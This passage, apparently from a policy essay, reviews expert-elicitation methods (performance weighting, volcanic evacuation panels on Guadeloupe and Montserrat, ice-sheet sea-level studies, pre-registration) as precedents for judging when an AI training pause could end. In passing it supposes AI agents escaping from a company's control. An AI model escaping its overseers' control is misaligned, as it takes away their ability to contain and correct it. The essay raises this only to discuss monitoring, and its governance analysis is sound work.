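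Testing the weights on the same questions used to set them can hide a failure. In one study, which Colson and Cooke call San Diego, performance weighting clearly beat equal weighting on the full set of seed questions, but on held-back questions its score was less than half as high.

### Evidence from outside the database

Cooke invented the classical model, helped to assemble the database and co-wrote the two most recent analyses in the table. The data are public, so his critics can repeat the work. Eggstaff's team was more independent, although Mazzuchi belonged to it and later worked with Cooke. The main measure in these tests was also the model's own score, the product of calibration and information. When Eggstaff and colleagues instead compared medians on held-back questions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 percent of their comparisons.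 This makes it less likely that the advantage comes only from the choice of measure, but all the comparisons came from panels that had used Cooke's method.

In other studies, the advantage of performance weighting is smaller or less consistent. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite three studies as evidence that equal weights do about as well as other weights, or only slightly worse. Colson and Cooke cite one of the three, by Flandoli and colleagues, in favor of performance weighting. Both readings could be right if the advantage is small.

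*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared weighting by past performance with averaging, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. Weighting made little difference to most forecasts of cases. For deaths, its effect depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. Under one procedure, weighting improved the combination of computer models but worsened the combination of human forecasts, while under another it did the opposite.

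The reef exercise used the IDEA protocol, so its experts had discussed the questions before giving their final answers. Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model's weights to its eight groups. The typical calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and the model's optimized weights, which use the best-performing cut-off. Optimized weights raised the information score from 1.14 to about 1.6, so performance weighting again gave narrower ranges. But in some groups, they produced best estimates that were less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues tested the weights only on the questions that had set them, so the results may overstate even this modest gain. They stress that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance.

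### From seed questions to target questions

In cross-validation, experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same session. An authority needs to know whether they will also do well on the target questions, which may be harder and concern a more distant future. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015) set off a debate about this. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the critics' case that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on.

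Hanea, McBride and colleagues looked for such differences in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Participants used the IDEA protocol to give probabilities for political, economic and military events, most of which would be settled within a year. The organizers put the previous year's most accurate forecasters in one group without telling them it was special. In 2013–14 that group was more accurate than the others, and the same happened in the other years that had such a group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting the group's members by their classical model scores improved its accuracy slightly further. That gain wasn't significant either, and the researchers measured it on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

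This is closer to the real problem than cross-validation is, because the forecasters earned their places on one year's questions and answered new ones the next. It suggests that skill lasts from year to year when the questions stay similar. It does not show that skill carries over to questions about a more distant future, and the record of the Dutch weather forecasters is a reason to doubt that it does. The critics have no better evidence for equal weights on such questions, because they cannot show that the average is well calibrated when the answers are unknown.

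### When the extra work is worth doing

Seed questions take time to write and to answer. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef whose answers would arrive within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. They suggest the effort is justified when a lot depends on the answer and someone may challenge it in court, as with the Great Lakes fisheries. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the effort in any good elicitation goes into defining the questions clearly, which the organizers should do anyway. They think it is harder to find analysts who understand the method and can explain it to the people in charge.

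A decision to end an AI pause would easily meet the test of importance. Organizers should therefore ask seed questions if they can find at least 15 good ones, the minimum that Hanea and Nane recommend for a full workshop. They should do this even if they end up weighting the experts equally, because without seed questions nobody can check whether the panel's average is calibrated on any question.

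Before the authority uses the scores as weights, at least one expert, and preferably several, should be well calibrated, and the weights should beat equal weights on held-back questions as well as on the full set. The authority can write these conditions down before the experts answer, with equal weights as the fallback. It should also publish the result under both methods. If both results fall on the same side of the risk limit, the choice of weights does not affect the decision. If they fall on opposite sides, an authority that fears a disaster more than a delay could require both to meet the limit, provided it adopted this rule before seeing the answers.

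## Repeating the judgment as evidence changes: the record at volcanoes

Officials who evacuate the land around a volcano must eventually decide when to let people back. They cannot see what is happening underground, and a quiet month may be only a lull. Waiting also harms evacuees, who go without their homes and often their income while the land stays closed. Reopening evacuated land is therefore the closest precedent for deciding when an AI pause can end. The record is also better than for most judgments of this kind, because volcanologists often learn within months whether a forecast was right.

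### The quarrel on Guadeloupe

In 1902 Montagne Pelée, on the French island of Martinique, killed as many as 29,000 people with a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash. French officials had that disaster in mind during the 1976 unrest at La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs what each side knew and said. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year when the volcano exploded unexpectedly on July 8. About 25,000 people fled without an evacuation order, and almost all had gone home within two weeks.

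The scientists disagreed about whether new magma was rising. If it was, the volcano could erupt as Pelée had in 1902; otherwise it would probably produce only steam explosions, which throw out old rock. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris geophysics institute, saw no sign of magma and thought a flow like Pelée's was extremely unlikely. On August 10 John Tomblin, who headed a research unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25 percent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 percent chance of a large eruption. Multiplying the two gives a 12.5 percent chance that magma was present and would cause a large eruption.

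Two days later, analysts reported that 40 percent of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean that magma was near the surface. On August 15 Tomblin and two French colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect, the senior French official on the island, ordered everyone out of the danger zone, about 73,600 people. The next day he put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

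Tazieff came back at the end of August and contradicted his colleagues. An explosion injured him at the summit on August 30, and the next day he said that people could safely return to work during daytime. In September the institute's new director co-signed a report that ruled out any optimistic reading of the evidence. But the glass thought to be fresh came from the deposits of an eruption in 1530. In October the institute removed Tazieff from his post. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes a public debate between opposing "truths" from a few strongly opinionated experts, which left many islanders distrustful of science.

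Officials reopened the land in stages. From September 6, people could pass the roadblocks in daytime to work in the less threatened areas, and in October some districts opened at night as well. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation, judged the direct risk to be low and recommended that people return. The evacuation formally ended on December 15. Between January 5 and March 1 the volcano exploded nine more times, and the last explosion was the third largest of the crisis. If officials had made an end to explosions their test for reopening, the test would have been met in December, three weeks before the explosions resumed. Nobody died, because the explosions never turned into the feared eruption.

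The evacuation cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates. Some people on Guadeloupe still think it was unnecessary.

### What the evidence supported

Hincks and colleagues went back to the 1976 observations with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram that links hidden causes, such as rising magma, to the signs they may produce, with a probability for each link. A doctor reasons in a similar way from symptoms to a disease. Suppose the chance that magma is rising is 20 percent before anyone has measured the gases. A certain gas appears in 60 percent of cases when magma is rising and in 15 percent when it is not. If instruments detect the gas, then

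probability of rising magma = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.50

If the laboratory later withdraws the measurement, the analyst deletes it and the probability returns to 20 percent. In 1976 nobody could calculate how much of the alarm depended on the glass.

Seven volcanologists provided the probabilities for the links at a two-day meeting in 2007. After discussing the network, each privately gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for questions such as how likely the ground is to deform if magma has intruded 5 to 10 kilometers down. For August 31, 1976, the network gave a probability of about 50 percent for no eruption and about 40 percent for an eruption of magma or a blast. The evidence therefore supported neither Tazieff's reassurance nor the prefect's near certainty.

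Hincks and colleagues sensibly conclude that the prefect could have defended the evacuation on this evidence, even though the most likely single outcome was no eruption. The scientists had quarreled over what the volcano would do, but the prefect only needed to know whether the chance of a disaster was too high for the people living below the volcano, and a 12.5 percent chance might have been enough to justify evacuating them.

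The 40 percent figure is less reliable than the general conclusion. The seven experts, who included the study's authors, knew how the crisis had ended and admitted they could not recreate the thinking of 1976. Knowing that no magma had erupted may have lowered their estimates, while sympathy for officials who had faced a hard choice may have raised them.

### Scoring the scientists on Montserrat

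After Guadeloupe, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo published a proposal in 1994 for using Cooke's classical model to combine volcanologists' opinions during a crisis. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 12,000 inhabitants. Within weeks, scientists there became the first to use the method in a volcanic emergency.

Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, says the organizers wrote the seed questions in a hurry. One asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide, and another asked for the published cost of a well-known evacuation. These tested judgment about volcanic hazards in general, not about the island's volcano. More than 70 people had worked at the island's observatory by 2006, and nearly all of them had answered the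 questions semi-confidentially. They included local technicians, who often knew the eruption better than visiting professors did. Aspinall thinks nobody would have taken much notice of the technicians in an ordinary hierarchy.

The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Analysts can reduce such a gap by calculating calibration scores as if there had been fewer seed questions. On Montserrat, counting each question as a third of a question cut the ratio to 27. In the earlier example, the same adjustment would raise expert A's calibration score from 0.83 to 0.96 and expert B's from 0.0001 to 0.07. B would then pass a 0.05 cut-off, although seven of the ten true answers fell outside his ranges.

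The adjustment helps by giving more influence to people with differing views, which widens the combined range. Aspinall also says that people with a stake in the result find the flatter weights easier to accept. But the analyst can choose almost any degree of flattening, so the organizers of a panel on AI training would have to fix that degree in advance, like the choice of weighting.

From December 1997 a Risk Assessment Panel made regular assessments for the governments of Britain and Montserrat. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the British government replaced it in 2003. ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee meets in Montserrat for their 29th Review* (2024) lists five participants: the chair, Eliza Calder; the observatory's director, Graham Ryan; and three outside scientists, Nico Fournier, Fidel Costa and Eleonora Rivalta. The committee also reviews the quality of the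 observatory's work, so Ryan takes part in reviewing his own staff's work. His presence gives the others direct access to the people who know the data, but an outsider would want to know which judgments he contributed to.

### From scenarios to the risk of death

The committee usually met every six months, according to *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015). Members looked at the observatory's latest measurements, computer models and the histories of similar volcanoes. They then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, typically over the next year. These included an explosion, a sideways blast, and a large collapse of the lava dome, the mound of stiff lava that builds up over the vent. The members considered only major hazards because answering was tiring. An assessment was valid only until the next significant event, after which they had to update it.

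The danger to residents depends on more than the probability of a collapse, so analysts ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which plays out the coming months many times. In each run, the program draws at random whether a collapse happens, how far the flow travels and how many people it reaches, using the experts' probabilities and a census of where people live. If ten or more people die in 1 percent of the runs, the estimated probability of ten or more deaths is 1 percent.

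The assessment of December 1997, published by the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, divided the island into five areas. Area 5, nearest the volcano, was already empty. Anyone living there would have faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100. The risk was 1 in 450 in area 4, 1 in 5,000 in area 3, 1 in 120,000 in area 2 and 1 in 200,000 in area 1, in the far north. For comparison, the assessment also listed everyday risks. The risk in area 4 lay between a 40-year-old's yearly risk of dying from natural causes (1 in 850) and the risk from smoking ten cigarettes a day (1 in 200).

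The analysts also compared four ways of distributing the 4,089 remaining residents, and estimated the probability of different numbers of deaths over the next six months:

| Where people live | At least 1 death | At least 10 deaths | At least 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in December 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Area 4 emptied | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.2% |
| Areas 3 and 4 emptied | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
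| Everyone in area 1 | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Only 134 people lived in area 4. Moving them would have cut the chance of at least one death about 25-fold, but it would have reduced the chance of 50 or more deaths much less, from between 0.3 and 1.0 percent to 0.2 percent. To cut that chance substantially, officials would also have had to move the 600 or so people in area 3. Two officials could therefore read the same table and draw the boundary in different places if one set a limit on the chance of any death and the other set a limit on the chance of a mass disaster.

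The analysts then tested how much the uncertainty in their inputs affected the results. For rare disasters, the range of results for the existing population just overlapped the range with area 4 emptied, so the difference was marginal. Emptying area 3 as well had a clear benefit. The single simulation they started with was on the cautious side, near the 84th percentile of the repeated runs.

### What the scientists found and what officials decided

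The civil authorities, not the committee, decided which land to close or reopen. The observatory gave day-to-day advice and recommended changes in the hazard level. The committee could show the authorities what moving a boundary would achieve. In 2003, for example, it plotted two curves of the probability of different death tolls, one with the existing boundary and one with a larger evacuated area.

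Aspinall and Wadge found that most boundary decisions were consistent with the assessed risk, but they could trace few, if any, to a specific piece of the committee's advice. Officials had no formal duty to tell the scientists why they had moved a boundary. The officials also had no agreed level of tolerable risk to compare the estimates with, although scientists in New Zealand have set limits for their own staff's visits to the Whakaari volcano. An outsider can therefore check how the committee arrived at 1 in 450 but not why officials found that figure acceptable or unacceptable. For a judgment that an AI pause can end to be auditable, there would need to be a written record of both how the risk was estimated and why officials found it acceptable or unacceptable.

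A correct forecast also fails to protect people if they stay in the danger zone. On June 25, 1997, part of the dome collapsed and a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. According to the observatory, scientists had expected a large collapse for days or weeks. No one else died in the eruption up to 2014. Aspinall and Wadge write that several later flows could easily have killed or injured people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. This is good evidence that closing the land worked, but not that the boundaries were in the best place, because overcautious boundaries would have prevented those deaths too.

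Deciding when to reopen was harder, because the volcano kept stopping and starting. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (Wadge, Voight and colleagues) dates five phases in which lava emerged, separated by pauses of about 20, 25, 15 and 9 months. If officials had reopened land after a year without new lava, they would have done so during the first three pauses, and lava would have returned about 8, 13 and 3 months later. In September 2004, during the longest pause, *Montserrat volcano* (O'Mongáin) reported that the calm might have given residents a false sense of security. The committee was about to meet to judge whether the risk had fallen. Lava reappeared the following August. A company that had recorded no escapes by its AI agents for several months would face the same problem, particularly if the AI pause was the reason there had been none.

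The fifth phase ended in February 2010. Almost 15 years later, the committee still found that lava or explosions could return, though it called the chance of explosions or pyroclastic flows in the next year low. ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) Report Highlights Possibility of Controlled Access* describes the committee's proposal for Zone V, part of the restricted area. Officials could consider controlled access where the volcanic risk was low and comparable to the risk from the region's other natural hazards. The area around the dome would stay closed, and sites in neither category would get their own assessments. The government would decide after weighing the demand for sand mining, tourism and research. This division of work between the committee and the government is a good model for AI, where some kinds of training could restart while the riskiest stayed paused.

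### How the forecasts turned out

Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of the committee's scenario probabilities against what happened. They used the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. They then compared the experts with an "uninformed" baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (experts' Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

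A positive figure means the experts did better than the baseline. They did so in about 62 (83 percent) of the 75 scenarios that could have cost lives.

This is respectable, but a baseline without information is easy to beat when most of the events are rare. Suppose the baseline gives each of ten possible explosions a 50 percent chance, the experts give each a 10 percent chance, and two occur. The experts beat the baseline on the eight that did not occur, a success rate of 80 percent, even though explosions were twice as common as they had predicted. A count of successes also leaves out how badly the experts did on the other 13 or so scenarios. A harder test would compare the experts with someone who repeated the previous assessment, or with an equally weighted average of the same experts' estimates. Aspinall and Wadge had also worked on the assessments they were reviewing.

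They add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or been larger than the scenarios. But the scenarios in the December 1997 assessment included blasts with a probability of 1 in a million, so an eruption could hardly have exceeded them. Listing an event as possible is also much easier than predicting it.

Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) includes a frank review of the scientists' forecasts. They had correctly predicted that the eruption would be long, that pyroclastic flows on the eastern side would be the main danger, and that an unstable crater wall would crumble slowly over the following three months. Early on, they had given a significant explosive eruption a 10 percent chance, and one came on September 17, 1996. Their real failure was not recognizing the build-up to the explosion while it was happening.

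The same document contains a forecast that turned out to be poor, or at least poorly defined. In March 1997, 15 scientists estimated how much longer the eruption would last. Their average was 2.4 years, with an upper limit of about 50, and the observatory warned readers not to take the average literally. Lava stopped a year later, returned after 20 months, and stopped for the last time nearly 13 years after the estimate. The eruption therefore lasted either one more year or about 13, depending on whether a 20-month pause ends an eruption. The question should have specified how long the volcano must be quiet before the eruption counts as over.

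### Why volcanologists could learn from their forecasts

The committee kept its method largely unchanged from 1997, so that a change in the estimated risk would reflect a change in the volcano and not in the calculation. Aspinall and Wadge argue that suddenly switching models could have made the estimates jump and led officials to doubt them. But any error in the method stays in every assessment. Analysts who want to improve a model can avoid both problems by running the old and new versions side by side for a time.

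By repeating its questions, the panel also built up forecasts on the same subject, in the same form, whose outcomes were known within six months or a year. Most panels lack such forecasts. They would have made better seed questions than the ones written in the first weeks of the crisis. But according to Aspinall's 2006 account, everyone's scores still came from the original set, though the scientists had by then made several years of forecasts about the volcano itself.

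These repeated assessments required steady monitoring. The observatory recorded earthquakes, gas, ground movement and the size of the dome, so the experts had comparable evidence at each meeting and a reliable record of what happened afterwards. If an AI company changed how it counted escapes between two assessments, it could not tell whether its agents had become safer.

Volcanologists can also score a forecast whether or not officials act on it, because a pyroclastic flow is just as easy to record if the village in its path has been evacuated. A panel on AI training would lack this advantage whenever the pause continued.

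## Judging what cannot yet be observed: the record in climate science

A glaciologist who estimates how far melting ice will raise the sea by 2100 may not live to learn whether the estimate was right. People who plan sea walls need the estimate now, so climate scientists have used structured expert elicitation to produce it. A claim that an AI model will stay safe for years after a restart likewise can't be checked before the decision to restart.

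The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets hold about 99.5 percent of the world's glacier ice. They gain mass from snowfall and lose it when the surface melts or solid ice flows into the sea. Scientists understand the melting fairly well but the flow much less. Satellites have measured whole ice sheets only since 1992, too short a time to distinguish a lasting trend from natural swings.

### Thirteen experts and four seed questions

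The first of two linked studies, *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013), began in 2010. Of the 26 leading experts invited, 14 answered, and 13 of those answered the same eleven main questions again in 2012. Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how fast Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each be raising sea level in 2100. The main results were based on the experts' own views of future warming, which when pooled came to about 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

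Aspinall, who had helped bring the classical model to Montserrat, used it again in this study, but with only four seed questions. One was how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost per square meter in 2009–10. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says that even ten seed questions can reveal only gross differences between experts. If one true answer falls in each of an expert's four bins, her 90 percent ranges miss two of the four answers, yet her calibration score is still about 0.25. With the same proportions over 16 questions, her score would be about 0.001.

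The pooled answers gave a median sea level rise from the ice sheets of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 84 cm. Adding mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater gave a total range of 33 to 132 cm.

Bamber and Aspinall asked experts whether the recent loss of ice reflected a long-term trend or natural variability, and which answer looked more likely depended on how the experts were weighted. With equal weights, the average probability of a long-term trend was about 60 percent in both 2010 and 2012. With performance weights, it was 34 percent in 2010 and 50 percent in 2012. They sensibly concluded that the experts did not know which it was.

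When experts answered the same questions in 2010 and again in 2012, their estimates of the ice sheets' total contribution to sea level rise were almost perfectly correlated. But the upper estimate for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while the median hardly changed. An authority that followed only the medians would have missed the change that mattered most for judging the risk of disaster.

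### How a yearly rate became a total

The experts had estimated rates in 2100, not the total rise by then. To get the total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year to the experts' figure for 2100. For the median of 5.4 mm a year, that gives

(0.9 + 5.4) / 2 × 90 years = 284 mm

or about 28 cm, close to the published 29. If the rate stayed low for decades and then rose quickly to the same figure, the total would be smaller.

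Adding up the estimates for the three ice sheets required further assumptions. The experts had supplied only three points on each ice sheet's distribution, so Bamber and Aspinall filled in the rest by fitting lognormal curves, which have a long upper tail. They also chose values for how closely the ice sheets would vary together. *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015) showed how much the upper end depended on such choices. A lognormal curve needs a lowest possible value, which nobody had asked the experts to give. Changing that value alters the fit, most of all at the top of the range.

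| Treatment of the same experts' answers | 95th percentile for the rise by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall's published result | 84 cm |
| Curves that pass exactly through the pooled percentiles | 117 cm |
| Curves whose lowest value is −3 mm a year for every ice sheet | 70 cm |
| De Vries and van de Wal's own method, with all experts equal | 53 cm |

They also objected that pooling hid the experts' disagreement, so their own method showed a spread around each percentile. The middle half of the spread around 53 cm ran from 38 to 77 cm. They wrote that with experts this far apart, "we do not know" would not be far from the truth.

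In *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that de Vries and van de Wal had misunderstood the weights. The critics had written that the weights drew on the experts' ratings of their own expertise, but the study had collected those ratings without using them. Bamber and his colleagues also pointed out that the critics' method amounted to averaging percentiles, which often gives overconfident ranges. On the fitted curves, they said the software did not require anyone to choose a lowest value, but they accepted that other curves were possible.

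The reply was right about the weights and weakened the case for the 53 cm figure, but it did not address the complaint about the question. In *Response to commentary* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal repeated that nobody had asked the experts for the total rise. Asking would have tested both the assumptions and the experts' consistency. They added that only five of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight, which made it doubtful whether the result represented "the experts".

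De Vries and van de Wal also reported that they could not reproduce the pooled figures from the published tables, even with equal weights. They had expected the equally weighted result to be a simple average of the experts' figures. The classical model averages probabilities instead, which gives different percentiles and may explain the mismatch. If so, two competent readers could not repeat the calculation even though the data were sound. Organizers have to publish the exact procedure along with the answers so that others can audit the judgment.

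### The 2018 panel

The second study corrected several of these weaknesses. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) held two-day workshops in Washington and near London in early 2018, with 22 experts in all. The researchers asked the experts 16 seed questions and publicly archived the data and workshop materials. The experts now estimated amounts instead of yearly rates, separately for snowfall, melting and ice flow on each ice sheet.

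The experts gave estimates for two fixed paths of warming, which reached 2°C and 5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2100 and then leveled off. Fixing the temperature separated their disagreements about ice from any disagreements about future emissions or how strongly the climate responds to them. The organizers of an AI panel could likewise specify the model, the safeguards and the amount of training before asking experts about harm.

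Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* why they used only 20 of the 22 sets of answers. One expert had understood the three processes differently from the questionnaire, and another had misread the starting values. These were good reasons to exclude the answers, but the organizers discovered the errors only after the experts had answered, and they couldn't get corrected figures from the second expert in time. Asking a short trial question and checking the answers on the spot might have made both sets usable.

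These are the published estimates of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level from 2000 onward:

| By the year | Median and 90% range, 2°C path | Median and 90% range, 5°C path |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 cm (1–27) | 12 cm (1–38) |
| 2100 | 26 cm (3–81) | 51 cm (7–178) |
| 2200 | 72 cm (5–231) | 130 cm (5–750) |
| 2300 | 120 cm (0–426) | 225 cm (14–988) |

With glaciers and the expansion of seawater included, the 95th percentile for 2100 on the hotter path was above 2 meters.

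The upper ends of the ranges depend on whether several quantities are high at once. Bamber and colleagues asked experts, for example, how likely melting in Greenland would be to exceed their 95th percentile if ice flow from there exceeded its own 95th percentile. If the two are unrelated, the answer is 5 percent. The effect of dependence grows with the number of quantities. Three unrelated quantities all exceed their 95th percentiles one time in 8,000, while three that always move together do so one time in 20.

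Accounting for the experts' answers to these questions raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent. For 2300 on the hotter path, before adding the ice loss already under way, the 95th percentile rose from 8.2 to 9.7 meters. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalyzed the answers with a more flexible model and again found that these links made very high values more likely. Common statistical shortcuts miss this effect because they treat extreme values as unrelated even when ordinary values are correlated.

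### What the weights changed

Eight of the 20 experts had calibration scores above 0.01. The cut-off that scored best on the seed questions would have kept only two of them. Bamber and colleagues kept all eight so that more views counted. This barely lowered the product of calibration and information, which was 0.48 with eight experts and 0.49 with two. Those two experts still held 58 percent of the weight.

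The supplement compares that optimized two-expert combination with an equally weighted one of all 20. For 2100 on the hotter path, the median ice-sheet contribution was 81 cm with equal weights and 51 cm with optimized weights, and the 95th percentile was 177 cm and 130 cm, respectively. These figures treat the processes as unrelated and leave out the ice loss already under way, which would add about 8 cm. If a city accepts at most a 5 percent chance that the ice sheets add more than 150 cm, its defenses would meet that limit only with the optimized weights.

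Weighting made little difference among the eight experts who passed the cut-off. With the links between processes included, their median was 46 cm with equal weights and 43 cm with performance weights. Excluding the other 12 experts therefore had far more effect than how the remaining eight were weighted. That exclusion is harder to defend than the scores suggest, because the equally weighted combination of all 20 had a calibration score of 0.13 on the seed questions, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results on those questions were therefore not a strong reason to reject its higher estimates.

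The weights were also unstable. Cooke and colleagues cross-validated the 2018 panel by setting the weights on 13 of the 16 seed questions and testing them on the other three, in all 560 possible combinations. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. An expert with a weight of one supplies the panel's entire answer, so the choice of test questions could determine whether the answer came from one expert alone or ignored that expert completely. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method of weighting but do not validate any specific set of weights.

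The published eight-expert combination was steadier. Its calibration score stayed between 0.29 and 0.66 when Bamber and colleagues removed one seed question at a time, compared with 0.63 on the full set. This supports their decision to spread the weight across several experts. But the forecast for 2100, which a city would build to, can change even when the calibration score stays good. An organizer should report how much the answer to the target question changes each time a seed question is removed, along with the score.

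### Confidence in words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, expresses uncertainty partly in agreed terms. Its authors discuss the evidence and choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. On a separate scale for probability, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent.

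Bamber and colleagues' estimates were much higher than those in the IPCC's fifth assessment. After they adjusted for the different temperatures, the top of their likely range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise by 2100 was 94 cm under high emissions, against the IPCC's 35 cm. The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, used the 2018 panel's results but kept them apart from its main projections, which gave a likely total rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC used a second set of projections, which drew on the panel and on a computer model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, to warn that a rise approaching 2 meters could not be ruled out. It had low confidence in that figure because the evidence about the ice processes was limited and scientists disagreed about them.

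This was a reasonable way to use the elicitation. A planner who sees only a 95th percentile of 178 cm cannot tell whether it comes from well-tested physics or from a few people's guesses about ice cliffs collapsing on a scale nobody has observed. Adding "low confidence" makes the weakness of the evidence clear. But nobody can compare "low confidence" with a risk limit of 5 percent. The IPCC also does not score its confidence terms against outcomes, so readers have no record of how often its high-confidence statements prove right. An authority deciding whether AI training can restart would need both a probability and a plain account of how much evidence supports it.

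Experts sometimes disagree so much that a pooled probability reflects hardly any of their views. For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation to climate change* (2007), Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 climate scientists about the currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic. These currents may have a tipping point beyond which they would collapse. Eight of the 12 gave a probability clearly above zero that 4°C of warming by 2100 would trigger a collapse, and three of those eight put it above 40 percent. If a government had set a risk limit of 10 percent, some of these estimates would have been well below it and others more than four times as high. Publishing the individual answers beside the average would show the government that its decision depends on which experts it believes.

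### What can be tested before the answer arrives

One test of an elicitation is to run two panels separately and compare their answers. The American and European workshops used the same questions, and Bamber and colleagues describe the results as in good general agreement. For 2100 on the hotter path, the optimized medians were close, at 48 cm for the Americans and 42 cm for the Europeans. On the cooler path they were proportionally further apart, at 21 and 11 cm. A large gap shows that the result depends on who was on the panel, but close agreement is weaker evidence that the result is reliable, since glaciologists on both continents read the same journals and can share the same mistake.

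Expert judgments can also be checked against past data. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* combined expert assessments with a model of Antarctica, then added measurements and evidence from past climates. Under one interpretation of the experts' answers, the 90 percent range for Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 was 14 to 55 cm before the data were added and 15 to 55 cm afterward. The data were consistent with the experts' views but barely narrowed the range, so most of what the experts believed about 2100 concerned behavior that the record could neither confirm nor refute. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers interpreted the ends of the experts' ranges.

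Forecasts for earlier dates will help only if the possible outcomes differ by then. The 2018 panel's medians for 2050 are 10 and 12 cm, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely, so measuring sea level in 2050 will do little to show which experts understood the dangerous processes. Bamber (2022) found that melting in Greenland and possible instabilities in the flow of West Antarctic ice caused most of the experts' uncertainty about this century. Measuring those two processes directly could show that an expert's reasoning was wrong long before total sea-level rise did. An AI panel could likewise ask each expert which early signs would change her estimate, and record the answer before anyone looks for those signs.

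Analysts can also test whether a result holds after small changes to the panel. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, removed experts and seed questions from 49 studies and recalculated the calibration scores of the combined answers. The scores were more stable in studies with more experts. More seed questions made the scores more stable for some ways of combining the answers but made no clear difference for others. This tests the method's stability in general and provides no new evidence about the ice.

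These tests can expose bad judgments, but passing them does not show that a judgment about 2100 is right. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that it can be hard to calibrate experts on events that nobody has observed and that arise from poorly understood processes. It also notes that assessments of future sea level have diverged in recent decades as the science improved. The two ice-sheet studies fit that pattern. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers identified new ways for ice to collapse and new effects that might slow its loss, and the experts' uncertainty grew. If research on AI models also increases experts' uncertainty, a rule that ends a pause once their ranges have narrowed could prolong the pause as they learn more.

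## Criteria fixed before the evidence is seen

If the rule for ending a pause is fixed in advance, critics can object to a poor one, such as ending the pause once the experts' ranges have narrowed, before anyone relies on it. They lose that chance if a company chooses its test after seeing the results. Suppose a model that is still dangerous has a 20 percent chance of passing each of ten independent safety tests. If the company has to name one test beforehand, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing, but if the company can run all ten and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

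A pre-registered criterion is a test or decision rule that the organizers fix and publish before they see the evidence or the experts' answers. Medical researchers made the practice common. If they register deaths as the main outcome of a drug trial, they can't later present a fall in blood pressure as the main outcome instead. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Other research practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

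### What the organizers can fix

Each part of an elicitation leaves room for somebody to steer the result, and a written rule can close most of it.

| Fixed in advance | Discretion it removes |
|---|---|
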